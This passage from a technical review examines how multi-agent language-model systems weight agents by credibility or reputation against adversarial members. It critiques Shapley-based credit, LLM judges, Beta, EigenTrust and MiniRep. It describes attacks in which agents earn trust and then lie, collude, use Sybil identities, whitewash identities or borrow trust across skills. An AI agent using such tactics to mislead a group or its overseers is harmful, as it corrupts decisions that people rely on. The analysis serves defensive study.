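Ebrahimi and colleagues compute contributions in two ways. For groups that don't communicate, they use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the group's result when that agent joins. For n agents,

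φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the value of the result that group S would produce and |S| is its size.

For example, suppose three agents decide by majority vote, and A and B are right while C is wrong. A correct result is worth 1, and a wrong result, a tie or an empty group is worth 0. If C joins first, the value stays at 0. If C joins second, it ties the vote with the correct agent already there, and the value falls from 1 to 0. If C joins third, A and B outvote it and the value stays at 1. Each position is equally likely, so C's average contribution is −1/3. The full group is worth 1, which leaves 4/3 for A and B, or 2/3 each. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the scores of A and B rise from 0.5 to 0.567 and C's falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

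An agent receives a lower Shapley value for a right answer when the others are right too, so the value does not measure accuracy. If C had also been right, any one of the three could have produced the correct result alone, and each would have received 1/3.

### When a harmful agent's score would rise

When two agents give the same wrong answer and outvote a correct third, the formula raises their scores and lowers the correct agent's. If a wrong result is worth −1, as on the system's own reward scale, the correct agent's Shapley value is 2/3 and each wrong agent's is −5/6. The group's reward is also −1, so the formula multiplies two negative numbers for each wrong agent. With a learning rate of 0.2, the wrong agents' scores rise from 0.5 to 0.583, while the correct agent's falls to 0.433.

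The published paper does not discuss negative contributions, but it states that contributions sum to 1, which suggests a fix. Shapley values sum to the group's reward (when an empty group is worth 0), which here is −1. Dividing each value by the reward gives contributions of −2/3, 5/6 and 5/6, which sum to 1. The update then raises the correct agent's score to 0.567 and lowers each wrong agent's score to 0.417.

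Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) do the same division in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a proposal for training groups of language models. They define an agent's credit ratio as its Shapley value divided by the group's reward, then multiply the ratio by the reward. This returns the Shapley value, so an agent's share of the reward keeps the right sign. The division also avoids counting the reward twice. Without it, if an answer's reward were 0.5, the agents' contributions would already sum to 0.5, and the formula would halve that total to 0.25.

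The supplementary source code from Ebrahimi and colleagues may contain a correction that the paper leaves out. Their results give some reason to think so. Groups of Llama 3.2 agents that did not communicate fully solved only about a third of the competition problems in MATH, yet the credibility weights still improved accuracy by 5.75 percentage points. That improvement would be surprising if, in most failures, the scoring had rewarded the agents responsible.

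### Keeping scores between 0 and 1

The paper defines a credibility score as a number between 0 and 1 but describes no step that enforces the upper limit. With η = 0.1 and contributions between 0 and 1, one update can change a score by at most 10%, so a score never reaches 0, but it can exceed 1. If five agents contribute equally and the group's answer is always fully correct, each score grows by 2% per question and exceeds 1 on the 36th.

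Capping scores at 1 would be harmful because, in a group that is usually right, most agents would eventually reach the cap and have equal weights. This happened with the simple reliability rule that Beskorovainyi tested on shop-product labels.

Two worked examples in the paper suggest that the experiments used a somewhat different update. The reward is −1 in both and no contribution is negative, so the printed formula cannot raise any agent's score. Yet an agent with a contribution of 0.15 rises from 0.4593 to 0.4617, and two agents with contributions of zero gain about 2%. All ten new scores fit the following rule to within about 0.0002:

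new score = old score × (1 + 0.1 × (contribution − 1/5) × reward).

This rule compares each agent's contribution with the average for a group of five. Using the printed formula and then rescaling the scores to keep their total constant would give almost the same numbers. Either version would explain why the plotted scores in the main experiments stay between roughly 0.25 and 0.6 over 100 questions. Under the printed formula alone, an average contributor to a group that earns a reward of 1 on three quarters of the questions and −1 on the rest would finish at about 1.3. Neither this rule nor the rescaling strictly prevents a single agent's score from passing 1.

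A weighted vote or a centroid depends only on the ratios between scores, and the printed and fitted rules change these ratios in nearly the same way. Under both rules, the ratios can keep growing. Suppose the group is always right and the judge credits one agent with 28% of every answer and the other four with 18% each. After 142 questions, the first agent outweighs the other four combined. Given enough questions, any steady difference in credit lets one agent control the result, whereas a log-odds weight would settle at a level set by the agent's accuracy.

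### Why a judge replaces the Shapley value

Computing Shapley values is manageable for a small group of agents that don't communicate. Five agents form 32 subgroups, counting the empty one, and the system can combine the stored answers for each. When agents exchange messages, an agent's final answer depends on who else was present, so the system has to rerun the discussion with each subgroup to find out what it would have answered. Each additional agent doubles the number of subgroups. If a language model combines or grades the answers, every subgroup also needs further model calls.

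Yang and colleagues suggest a partial rerun that replays the original discussion up to the missing agent's first message, then has the remaining agents generate new messages with the same random seeds. This avoids regenerating the earlier messages but does not reduce the number of subgroups. They present the idea as theory and leave experiments to later work.

Ebrahimi and colleagues instead make one judge call per question. The judge reads the message log, the agents' answers and the final answer, then gives each agent a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to 1. The agents never see the numbers, so they cannot tailor their behaviour to them. In the published prompt, the researchers ask the judge for each agent's direct and indirect contribution, but they do not include the reference answer or ask whether the influence was helpful.

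The judge never assigns negative contributions, which removes the sign problem when the group is wrong but creates a different weakness when the group is right. An adversary that argued hard for a wrong answer and lost should get a negative contribution, but the lowest the judge can give is zero. If the judge gives it 0.2 for taking an active part in the discussion, the printed formula raises the adversary's credibility score. The fitted rule would leave the score unchanged, since 0.2 is the average contribution.

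*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) shows a finer division of credit by comparing three rules on one run of a group trained to solve problems together. If every member receives the team's reward, a member who made only wrong claims gets as much as the others. If members are rewarded for the value of their own submissions, two members who report the same finding both get full credit. The paper's version of Shapley credit splits the credit for the shared finding and deducts credit for each wrong claim from the member who made it. To use such a rule, a system must check individual claims and trace who made them, which is harder in a free-form debate.

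### How well a judge can assign blame

Zhang and colleagues, who designed MiniRep, argue that reputation systems built for marketplaces do not carry over to debate. A marketplace buyer can rate a particular seller, but a debate produces one combined answer. Nobody observes how much each agent contributed to that answer, so a judge's contribution scores are guesses.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that judge-based credibility scores closely approximate those based on Shapley values, citing the similar paths the two follow over time. But the Shapley-based scores come from groups that did not communicate, while the judge-based scores come from groups that did. In a test with one honest and one adversarial agent, the judge-based scores also stayed between roughly 0.55 and 0.85, while the Shapley-based ones covered roughly 0.2 to 1.0. A more direct test would have the judge score the groups that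 did not communicate, where exact Shapley values are available for each question.

The paper's two worked examples show how rough the judge's numbers can be. In the first, the right answer was D and the group answered C:

| Agent | Answer before discussion | Answer after discussion | Contribution | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none of A to D | 0.15 | 0.4593 → 0.4617 |
| 2 | B | C | 0.20 | 0.4143 → 0.4143 |
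| 3 | B | D (right) | 0.20 | 0.4224 → 0.4225 |
| 4 | B | D (right) | 0.25 | 0.4711 → 0.4688 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.20 | 0.4655 → 0.4656 |

Agent 5 argued for C, the wrong answer, throughout and lost no credibility. Agent 4 switched to C for part of the discussion but finished on the right answer, and it lost the most. Agent 1 never gave the right answer, yet it gained the most. In the second example, the judge put no blame on two agents and 40% on each of two others, which Ebrahimi and colleagues present as the judge correctly protecting the honest agents. But one agent again held to the group's wrong answer throughout, and it received an average share of the blame and kept the highest credibility score of the five.

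Larger tests also found it difficult to assign blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success and the agent that made it. They needed 84 hours and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also too inaccurate for practical use. The agents in these systems had separate roles and tools, so the figures do not directly predict how well a judge would do when all the agents answer the same question.

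*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that one reason for the low accuracy is that judges rely on correlations and often mistake a symptom of the failure for its cause. In a debate, the judge could blame an honest agent that repeated a false claim and overlook the adversary that introduced it.

Newer work suggests that part of the problem is how the judge reports what it has found. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations and found that the activations contained enough information to identify the step that caused a failure, even when the models did not name it in their answers. A method that used this information consistently outperformed direct prompting, the approach Ebrahimi and colleagues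 use.

A credibility system can tolerate a judge that is often wrong, provided its errors average out. In the example with three adversaries, suppose the judge wrongly assigns 10% of the blame to each honest agent and splits the remaining 80% among the adversaries. The honest agents then need 24 wrong answers to take control instead of 12. Systematic errors are more serious, because if the judge regularly blames the agents that repeat false claims, their scores will keep falling as the system answers more questions.

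### What the tests found

The main experiments used teams of two honest and three adversarial agents. All five agents in a team ran on the same small model, either Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The adversaries were prompted to produce plausible wrong answers and hide their role. For each question, the system drew six communication links at random from the ten possible pairs and could draw the same pair more than once. GPT-4o mini was the judge.

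The table shows accuracy with the same coordinator, without and then with credibility scores. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), the high-school mathematics and statistics part of MMLU, MATH, and a set of research questions with no single right answer.

| Agents | GSM8K | MMLU subset | MATH | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 33% → 40% | 1% → 52% |
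| Mistral | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% | 6% → 11.5% | 72% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% | 65%, no gain listed | 42% → 59% |

Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran these tests with the agents in a chain ordered by credibility. Across both arrangements, the scores improved accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons and lowered it by 7 points in one. The plots cover only 100 questions, so a ten-point gap between two independent runs has a standard error of about six points. Single comparisons are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. The jump from 1% to 52% is a special case, because a coordinator that scores 1% on open-ended questions probably has some other fault.

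However, a coordinator without scores is a weak baseline. Plain majority voting beat the credibility system on GSM8K with all three models, but it lost on the MMLU subset. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to errors in the contribution scores, which are harder to estimate for long chains of reasoning.

Preventing communication sometimes helped more than scoring. On GSM8K, Llama agents that worked alone reached 54.0% with equal weights and 57.6% with credibility weights, while communicating agents with credibility scores reached only 47.5%. On the MMLU subset, isolated agents with equal weights scored 35.0%, about the same as communicating agents with credibility scores (35.5%). On MATH, however, communicating agents did better, scoring 40.0% compared with 32.75% for isolated agents with credibility weights. The isolated groups used the centroid instead of the coordinator,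 so communication may not explain the whole difference.

Another test varied the number of adversaries on the MMLU subset from one to four. Accuracy with credibility scores stayed within two points of 31%, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this as evidence of stability. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Even with four honest members, the group did little better than guessing, which left little room for more adversaries to lower its accuracy. The test also always included at least one adversary, so it does not show how accurate the group is without any.

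In a further test, the five agents were arranged in a chain, and four of them were adversarial. The credibility system again came first, but it ordered the agents by credibility, while the rival methods used an unordered chain. Some of its lead may therefore come from the order of the agents rather than the weights.

### When the judge is weak

The 54% drop on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 as the judge occurred with the team of Qwen2.5 agents. Their accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 35% if the drop is relative, or to about 22% if it is in percentage points. Both are far below the 65% that the same agents reached without credibility scores, so a poor judge can make the system less accurate than it would be without scores. The weak judge sometimes returned malformed output, such as two contributions for a team of five. In at least some of the experiments, an answer counted as correct when the judge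 gave it a reward of 1, so part of the drop may come from bad grading instead of bad answers.

GPT-4o mini was too weak to judge answers to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It received a reference solution and test functions along with the group's program, but often gave full reward to programs that did not work. On a sample of 50 tasks, a single Llama agent scored 32% before communicating and 16% afterwards. The credibility system scored 16% in a chain and 12% with random links, a difference of only two tasks. The credibility scores did not repair the damage from communication in either arrangement. Running the test functions would have given a more reliable reward than asking a model to read them.

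More communication also makes the judge's task harder. On the MMLU subset, accuracy levelled off at six links and fell noticeably beyond seven. Longer logs can exceed the judge's input limit, and the system then compresses them and may discard the message that misled the group.

### The claim to survive an adversarial majority

Ebrahimi and colleagues say that their system can tolerate a majority of adversaries. This claim depends on the judge, because the answers alone cannot show which side of a divided group is honest. In the mathematics tests, the judge has superior ability, and the published grading prompt also gives it the reference solution.

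With feedback this good, surviving an adversarial majority is an old result. In the *weighted majority* algorithm, each expert starts with a weight of 1, the group follows the side with more weight, and every expert that was wrong has its weight multiplied by 1 − ε. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, derives a limit on the group's mistakes for yes-or-no questions. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2. An expert that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller than that. For n experts and ε no larger than one half, it follows that the group makes at most

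2(1 + ε)m + 2 ln(n)/ε

mistakes. With five experts and ε = 0.1, if the best one makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the group makes at most 54. This holds even if the other four are adversaries who collude and change their behaviour whenever they like. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no deterministic algorithm can improve on the factor of two, but that an algorithm can avoid it by picking an expert at random in proportion to weight.

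The weighted majority algorithm penalises each expert for its own mistakes, whereas the credibility update divides the group's reward among the agents. In the example with two honest agents and three adversaries, cutting each wrong agent's weight by 10% would give the honest agents most of the weight after four questions instead of 12. It would also need no contribution scores, so a judge that misreads the discussion could not distort the weights. The credibility update lacks this protection because it depends on how the judge divides the blame.

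Contribution scores could still help catch an adversary that persuades the others to give wrong answers and then submits a correct one, which a rule that checks only final answers would miss. But a system could also look for this by comparing each agent's answers from before and after the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not compare their system with a rule that scores each agent's own answers against the reference, so their experiments do not show whether contribution scores are worth the extra computation and noise.

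The experiments also do not include GPT-4o mini answering the questions itself, although Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a strong judge might do better alone. The system already calls the judge twice per question, once for the reward and once for the contributions, so a direct answer would take fewer calls.

The design makes more sense when reliable feedback is available only temporarily. An operator could learn the scores on practice questions with known answers, then use them on new questions without the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that a team can switch to any topology once it has learned the scores. However, their adversaries were told to mislead from the first question. An attacker who behaves well during practice would start the real task with a high score, and without the judge, later wrong answers would not lower it.

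## Attacks that earn trust first or come from colluding copies

Reputation systems face threats from attackers that behave well during practice and then start attacking, and from groups of accomplices, whose combined votes can matter more than any single score. Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks have faced such attacks for more than twenty years, and some of their scoring formulas now serve as baselines for language-model agents. MiniRep, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also checks each current answer before an agent's reputation counts.

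### Forty right answers, then an attack

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for traders in online markets. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, it is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the expected success rate if every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start. A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad outcome scores 0.8.

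An attacker that has given 40 right answers and no wrong ones scores 41/42, or 0.976. An honest agent that was right 32 times out of 40 scores 33/42, or 0.786. If the attacker then answers every question wrongly, its score is still 0.788 after ten wrong answers and drops below the honest agent's only after the eleventh, to 0.774. With a longer record of 400 right answers, the attacker can give about 100 wrong ones before it scores lower than an agent that is right 80% of the time.

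The delay arises because the score averages an agent's earlier honest behaviour with its later attacks. The Beta model gives each participant a fixed probability of success (ElSalamouny, 2009), but that probability changes when an agent starts attacking.

How much harm the attacker does in the meantime depends on how the system turns scores into votes. If it uses the scores directly as weights, the attacker starts with only 1.24 times the honest agent's weight. The log-odds formula, the most accurate rule for honest agents, gives the attacker a weight of log 41 = 3.71 and the honest agent log(33/9) = 1.30, so it takes three such honest agents to narrowly outvote the attacker.

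Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and by rating each other. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

### What forgetting costs honest agents

To react faster, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both r and s by a *forgetting factor* λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. With λ = 0.9, an answer from ten questions ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The table compares this with no forgetting and assumes the honest agent's mistakes are evenly spread.

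| | No forgetting | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's score after 40 right answers | 0.976 | 0.916 |
| Score of an honest agent that is right 80% of the time | 0.786 | 0.749 |
| Wrong answers until the attacker falls below the honest agent | 11 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the honest agent's score after 400 answers | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The last row shows the drawback of forgetting. Without forgetting, an honest agent's score settles as evidence accumulates. With λ = 0.9, it keeps fluctuating with recent luck, however long the agent has served. At any given moment, an agent that is right 90% of the time has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring below one that is right 80% of the time.

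Forgetting also helps an attacker recover, since three right answers after its three wrong ones bring it back level with the honest agent. An attacker also doesn't need a higher error rate than honest agents. If it is right on 80% of questions and saves its wrong answers for the ones it cares about, its long-run score looks like that of an honest agent with the same accuracy. Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback on valuable transactions to carry more weight, so that a string of trivial successes adds little to an agent's score. This works if the system knows which questions are valuable, but it still penalizes the attacker only after the damage is done.

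### Coordinated answers, false identities and fresh starts

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, which they drew from research on reputation systems and on software testing.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimized coordinated | Search for the wrong answer with the greatest estimated effect on the result |
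| Diverse collusion | Submit different proposals that support the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Answer honestly at first, then attack on every later task |
| Adaptive | Answer honestly at first, then let only some members attack |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one operation in an honest solution |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an honest solution |

Diverse collusion evades filters that detect duplicate texts, and the adaptive attack protects the scores of the members who hold back. The last two attacks are harder to spot by reading because their solutions are almost entirely correct.

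Colluders can also act during the discussion. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes groups that endorse one another to create a false consensus, discredit a chosen target, or undermine trust until the group cannot decide. An attacker may not need a high score. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who compromise agents with low reputations and use them to influence highly rated ones, whose recommendations people then accept.

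In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker uses many identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers several times and uses its extra identities to build up a false record, which misleads anyone who checks it. New identities can be dangerous even without a record. If Beta scores are the voting weights, eight newcomers at 0.5 each (4.0 in total) outvote five honest agents at 0.786 each (3.93 in total). Log-odds weights prevent this because a newcomer's weight is log 1 = 0, but they also give earned trust more influence, which weakens protection against turncoats.

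*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again. Under the Beta score, this helps an agent once its old identity falls below the starting score of 0.5. An agent with 40 right answers reaches that point after 41 wrong ones. A lower starting score removes the benefit, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that honest newcomers then have to work their way up too. The paper also lists *bad-mouthing*, in which participants give competitors unfairly low ratings.

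*Fortytwo* (2025), a system in which models rank one another's answers, cuts the weight of pairs that support each other too often. When a pair's mutual support c exceeds a threshold τ, typically 1.2 times the expected level, the system multiplies the pair's weight by exp(−λ(c − τ)), where the penalty λ is between 10 and 20. If support is measured as a share of rounds and the expected share is 20%, a pair that reaches 60% keeps under 3% of its weight at λ = 10. Honest copies of one model may also prefer each other's answers, so the rule can penalise them too. If an agent's reputation falls below a set level, Fortytwo cuts it to zero and makes the agent retake a test with known answers.

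### Trust earned on an easier skill

An attacker can also earn trust on easy tasks and use it on hard ones. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a router, which sends each task to the agent with the best score for the skill required. Agents often have few past tasks in a given skill, so the router also counts their results in related skills at a reduced weight β. With one related skill, an agent's score is

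(β × n₁ × o₁ + n₂ × o₂) / (β × n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of past tasks in the related and the required skill, and o₁ and o₂ are the average results. If an attacker has never tried the required skill, n₂ is zero and both β and n₁ cancel. Its score is simply o₁, so one perfect result on an easy task gives it a perfect score for the hard one.

Xia and Wang tested this attack on the published records of 14 agents from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The attacker had a perfect record in note-taking and no record in phone tasks, two skills in which the honest agents' results were strongly correlated (0.86). The router gave it the phone tasks, and the gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack worked as well from a new identity with eight note-taking tasks as from an established one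 with 24, and splitting the 24 tasks among up to six identities did not weaken it. The router did not choose an attacker whose record included some real failures on phone tasks.

Capping the borrowed evidence did not stop the attack. Neither did borrowing only between skills whose results are correlated, because these two skills were correlated. The attack failed only when the router ignored related skills for any agent with no record in the required skill. Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can get around this rule by attempting the required skill and failing. With β = 0.1, one failed phone task and 100 perfect note-taking tasks give the attacker a score of 10/11, or 0.91.

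The cancellation happens because this formula starts from no evidence. Adding the Beta score's one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would prevent it. With β = 0.1, one easy success would then give 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and the attacker would need 30 such successes to reach 0.8. The attack would be harder but still possible. According to Xia and Wang, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no *symmetric* reputation formula, meaning one that treats all identities alike, can be fully Sybil-proof.

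### EigenTrust and TrueSkill as baselines

EigenTrust avoids that symmetry by trusting some participants from the start. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Each peer rates every other by its good downloads minus its bad ones, counts negative totals as zero, and scales its ratings to sum to 1. A peer's global trust is then the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own trust. Because this definition is circular, the system repeats the calculation

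t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

until the trust values t stop changing. C is the table of ratings, p spreads trust over the pre-trusted peers, and a is the share that returns to them at each step.

That share, a, limits how much trust colluders can gain by rating only each other. If honest peers mistakenly place 10% of their trust in such a group and a is zero, the colluders end up with all the trust because none flows back out. With a = 0.15 and honest pre-trusted peers, they end up with 36%. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70% of peers colluded. They stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to the colluding group.

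TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, estimates each player's skill μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate from the rankings in each match. Zhang and colleagues treat each question as a match and score an agent by μ − 3σ, so an agent must do well on many questions to earn a high score. They then convert scores into weights exponentially, so an agent 10 points ahead of another counts 11 times as much.

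The version of EigenTrust compared with MiniRep lacks the feature that made the original resistant to collusion. A small verifier model estimates each agent's quality in place of the agents rating each other, so every row of the trust matrix C is the same. Each agent's weight is then 85% its quality record and 15% an equal share. The comparison therefore does not test EigenTrust's defence against colluding raters.

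### How MiniRep adjusts a reputation to the current answer

MiniRep first estimates the quality q of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier, a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters that predicts whether the answer is correct, normally provides 75% of the estimate. The rest depends on how well the answer agrees with the others, with copies of the same model counted as one source. When agreement is strong but the verifier's score is lower, the verifier's weight falls to 64%, so that its score cannot easily outweigh the agreement. Badly formatted answers lose up to a quarter of their score.

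A second, much smaller network looks for signs of an attack, such as attempts to override instructions or false claims that everyone agrees. MiniRep combines its output with the verifier's doubts into an alarm level. A low correctness estimate is not enough for a flag on its own, but it can be when the network's risk score is also high. MiniRep can also flag an answer that looks correct, if the risk score is very high and the text contains an attempted override or a false claim of agreement. It always flags a response from which it cannot extract an answer. The adjusted weight is

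historical weight × exp(3(q − median q) − 8 × risk) × penalties.

For an unflagged answer, the risk is a quarter of the alarm level or half the agent's record of past suspicious behaviour, whichever is larger. For a flagged answer, the risk is at least 0.9, and a further penalty multiplies the weight by 0.01. Together, the risk and the penalty reduce the weight to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original value. If an agent's earlier behaviour was suspicious, its weight is multiplied by 0.02.

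In the circle problem from the first section, three attackers with weights of 0.9 each outvoted seven honest agents with weights of 0.3 each, by 2.7 to 2.1. Suppose MiniRep flags none of the answers, but rates the honest ones at 0.7 for quality and 0.1 for alarm, and the wrong ones at 0.3 and 0.6. Each attacker's weight falls to 0.08 and each honest agent's to 0.25, so the right answer wins by 1.72 to 0.24. With equal alarm levels, a quality gap of 0.09 would have been enough to reverse the vote. But if the verifier gives the wrong answer the same scores as the right one, the attackers still win.

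### Limits on copies of the same model

Agents that run on the same underlying model form a *clone group*. MiniRep limits the group's total weight to

largest member's weight × (1 + 0.15(√m − 1)),

where m is the number of members. Three equally weighted copies together count 1.11 times as much as one, and ten copies 1.32 times. An attacker who runs many copies of a good model therefore gains little, provided that MiniRep knows they are copies.

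The same limit can work against honest agents. If the seven honest agents in the example all run on one model and the three attackers run on three different ones, the honest side's total drops from 1.72 to 0.31. It still beats the attackers' 0.24, but by a much smaller margin. The reduction is reasonable if copies share their mistakes, since seven copies then provide little more evidence than one. However, an attacker also benefits from using different models, or from claiming to.

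MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents. Where possible, it includes at least three clone groups and no more than three agents from any one group, and it considers blocked agents last. It reapplies the quality adjustment and the group limit to the seven, rescales their weights and combines their answers.

MiniRep updates reputations after the answer is final, using the same quality and risk estimates, so it never needs an answer key. It keeps a long-term quality average and a recent one that falls faster than it rises. One answer of quality 0.2 lowers a recent average of 0.8 to 0.62, and recovering half the loss takes nine answers of quality 0.8. This asymmetry penalizes alternating between honesty and attack more than a single forgetting factor does. MiniRep also restricts a flagged agent for at least three tasks.

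MiniRep's historical weights are also much more unequal than Beta scores. They grow with roughly the sixth power of the verifier's long-run estimate of the agent's correctness, so an agent with an estimate of 0.9 gets ten times the weight of one with 0.6 from this term alone. This can raise accuracy when the verifier is right about which agents are strong, but it also gives more influence to an attacker who earns the verifier's trust.

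### What the MiniRep tests found

In the first section's averages, MiniRep clearly led under attack only on mathematics, with 61.95% against 54.37% for Beta, the best rival. Each average covers 112 conditions, which combine the seven attacks, four mixes of strong and weak models, and four choices of which three agents to corrupt. On MATH, MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions.

On MATH, MiniRep led by 7 to 13 points in three of the four model mixes. In the fourth, where all agents ran on weaker models, it scored 35.71% and Beta scored 36.04%. On average across all mixes, the attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.80 points and Beta's by 0.88, which narrowed MiniRep's lead from 11.5 points to 7.6. MiniRep's advantage on mathematics therefore comes from choosing better answers in general, not from resisting attacks better than Beta. Both were far more resistant than a plain vote,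 which lost 15.5 points.

Attacks that build trust first test reputation most directly. In the attacks shown in the table, the malicious agents ran on the strongest models in a mixed team and behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks. The table gives the share of HumanEval Pro programs that passed.

| Method | No attack | On-off | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83% | 45% | 81% |
| TrueSkill | 77% | 51% | 80% |
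| Beta | 79% | 75% | 78% |
| EigenTrust | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniRep | 79% | 81% | 81% |

Three attackers out of ten nearly halved the plain vote's score, probably because the vote counts two programs as agreeing only if their code has the same structure. Honest programmers seldom write identical code, so three matching wrong programs can form the largest group.

The attack spoiled 6 of Beta's 70 attacked tasks, fewer than the long grace periods might suggest. Under the Beta formula, an attacker with 30 right answers falls behind an agent with 80% accuracy after eight wrong ones, and Beta also used only the seven agents with the highest scores. The attackers were easy to demote because they lied on every task until they had lost their reputations. None of the seven attacks alternates between rebuilding trust and exploiting it, or saves the wrong answers for valuable questions. The adaptive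 attack, in which only some members lied, barely reduced any method's score.

MiniRep's verifier did more than its attack detector to identify malicious answers. On MATH, the detector flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of the others. On HumanEval Pro, it flagged 9% and 5%. The verifier rated 98% of malicious MATH answers as low quality, but it also gave that rating to 45% of the remaining answers, many of which may have been wrong. The competing methods received the verifier's estimates only after each task, so they could not use them to choose the current answer. The tests did not include a simple vote weighted by the verifier's estimates, so they do not show how much reputation adds to such a vote.

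The results carried over to new attacks. When Zhang and colleagues left the arithmetic and boundary attacks out of the training data for the verifier and detector, MiniRep still led on MATH by 7.3 and 8.1 points. Attacks written to fool the verifier itself remain untested.

Other choices favour MiniRep or limit what its results mean:

- Every method worked from stored answers, without debate. Attackers could not persuade honest agents to change their minds, and MiniRep could not use changes between rounds as evidence.
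- The scores are point estimates from one set of 100 tasks per dataset. The 112 conditions reuse those tasks, so they are not 112 independent confirmations.
- The detector can flag at most three parseable answers out of ten, exactly the number of attackers. The selection of seven leaves out the same number. A fourth attacker would exceed both limits.
- MiniRep knows which model each agent runs on, and agents keep their identities throughout, so the tests include no whitewashing.

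### False feedback in a live registry

Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption about models reasonable in a managed system, where a registry can record each agent's provider and model. It is harder to satisfy in an open system such as ERC-8004, the blockchain protocol that Xiong and colleagues examined, where anyone can register an agent. ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the chain, had a valid description and listed at least one service. Owners write their agents' descriptions themselves, so an attacker could register ten copies of one model as ten different models.

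The feedback is no more reliable. The protocol averages ratings but accepts magnitudes up to 10³⁸, so one rating can move an agent's average to almost any value. To shift an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, though an attacker could still submit many cheap ratings at either limit.

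The protocol stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. On each of the three chains, at least 98.7% of feedback came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. One reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. On Base, one of the chains, the median cost of pushing an agent's average rating past 90 was about 1/259 of the median amount that agents received in payments.

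False feedback can lower scores as well as raise them. After Xiong and colleagues removed suspicious ratings, the median score among agents that still had other ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, where the removed feedback had been holding scores down.

ERC-8004's specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves users to decide which reviewers to count. Separate services are meant to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist. They recommend using a median or trimmed mean, limiting the influence of wallets funded from the same source, and requiring proof of a real transaction. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if their rating was successfully disputed. They have not tested these changes. A median alone would do little on the two chains where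 they flagged more than 90% of all feedback, because it only works when most ratings are honest.

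## Self-reported confidence and scores given by peers

A reputation reflects an agent's past behaviour, so it is little help in judging a newcomer or an agent that has just turned hostile. Some systems therefore score each answer as it arrives. The score can be the confidence reported by the agent that wrote the answer, or a *peer score*, which is a rating by another agent that received it. Most of these systems have no central program to collect the votes, so the agents must also reach agreement among themselves, which is difficult.

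### Why more than two thirds must be honest

Suppose agent A sends its answer to B and C, and the honest agents must record the same answer. B receives "3" from A, but C says it received "5" from A. B cannot tell whether A sent two different answers or C is lying.

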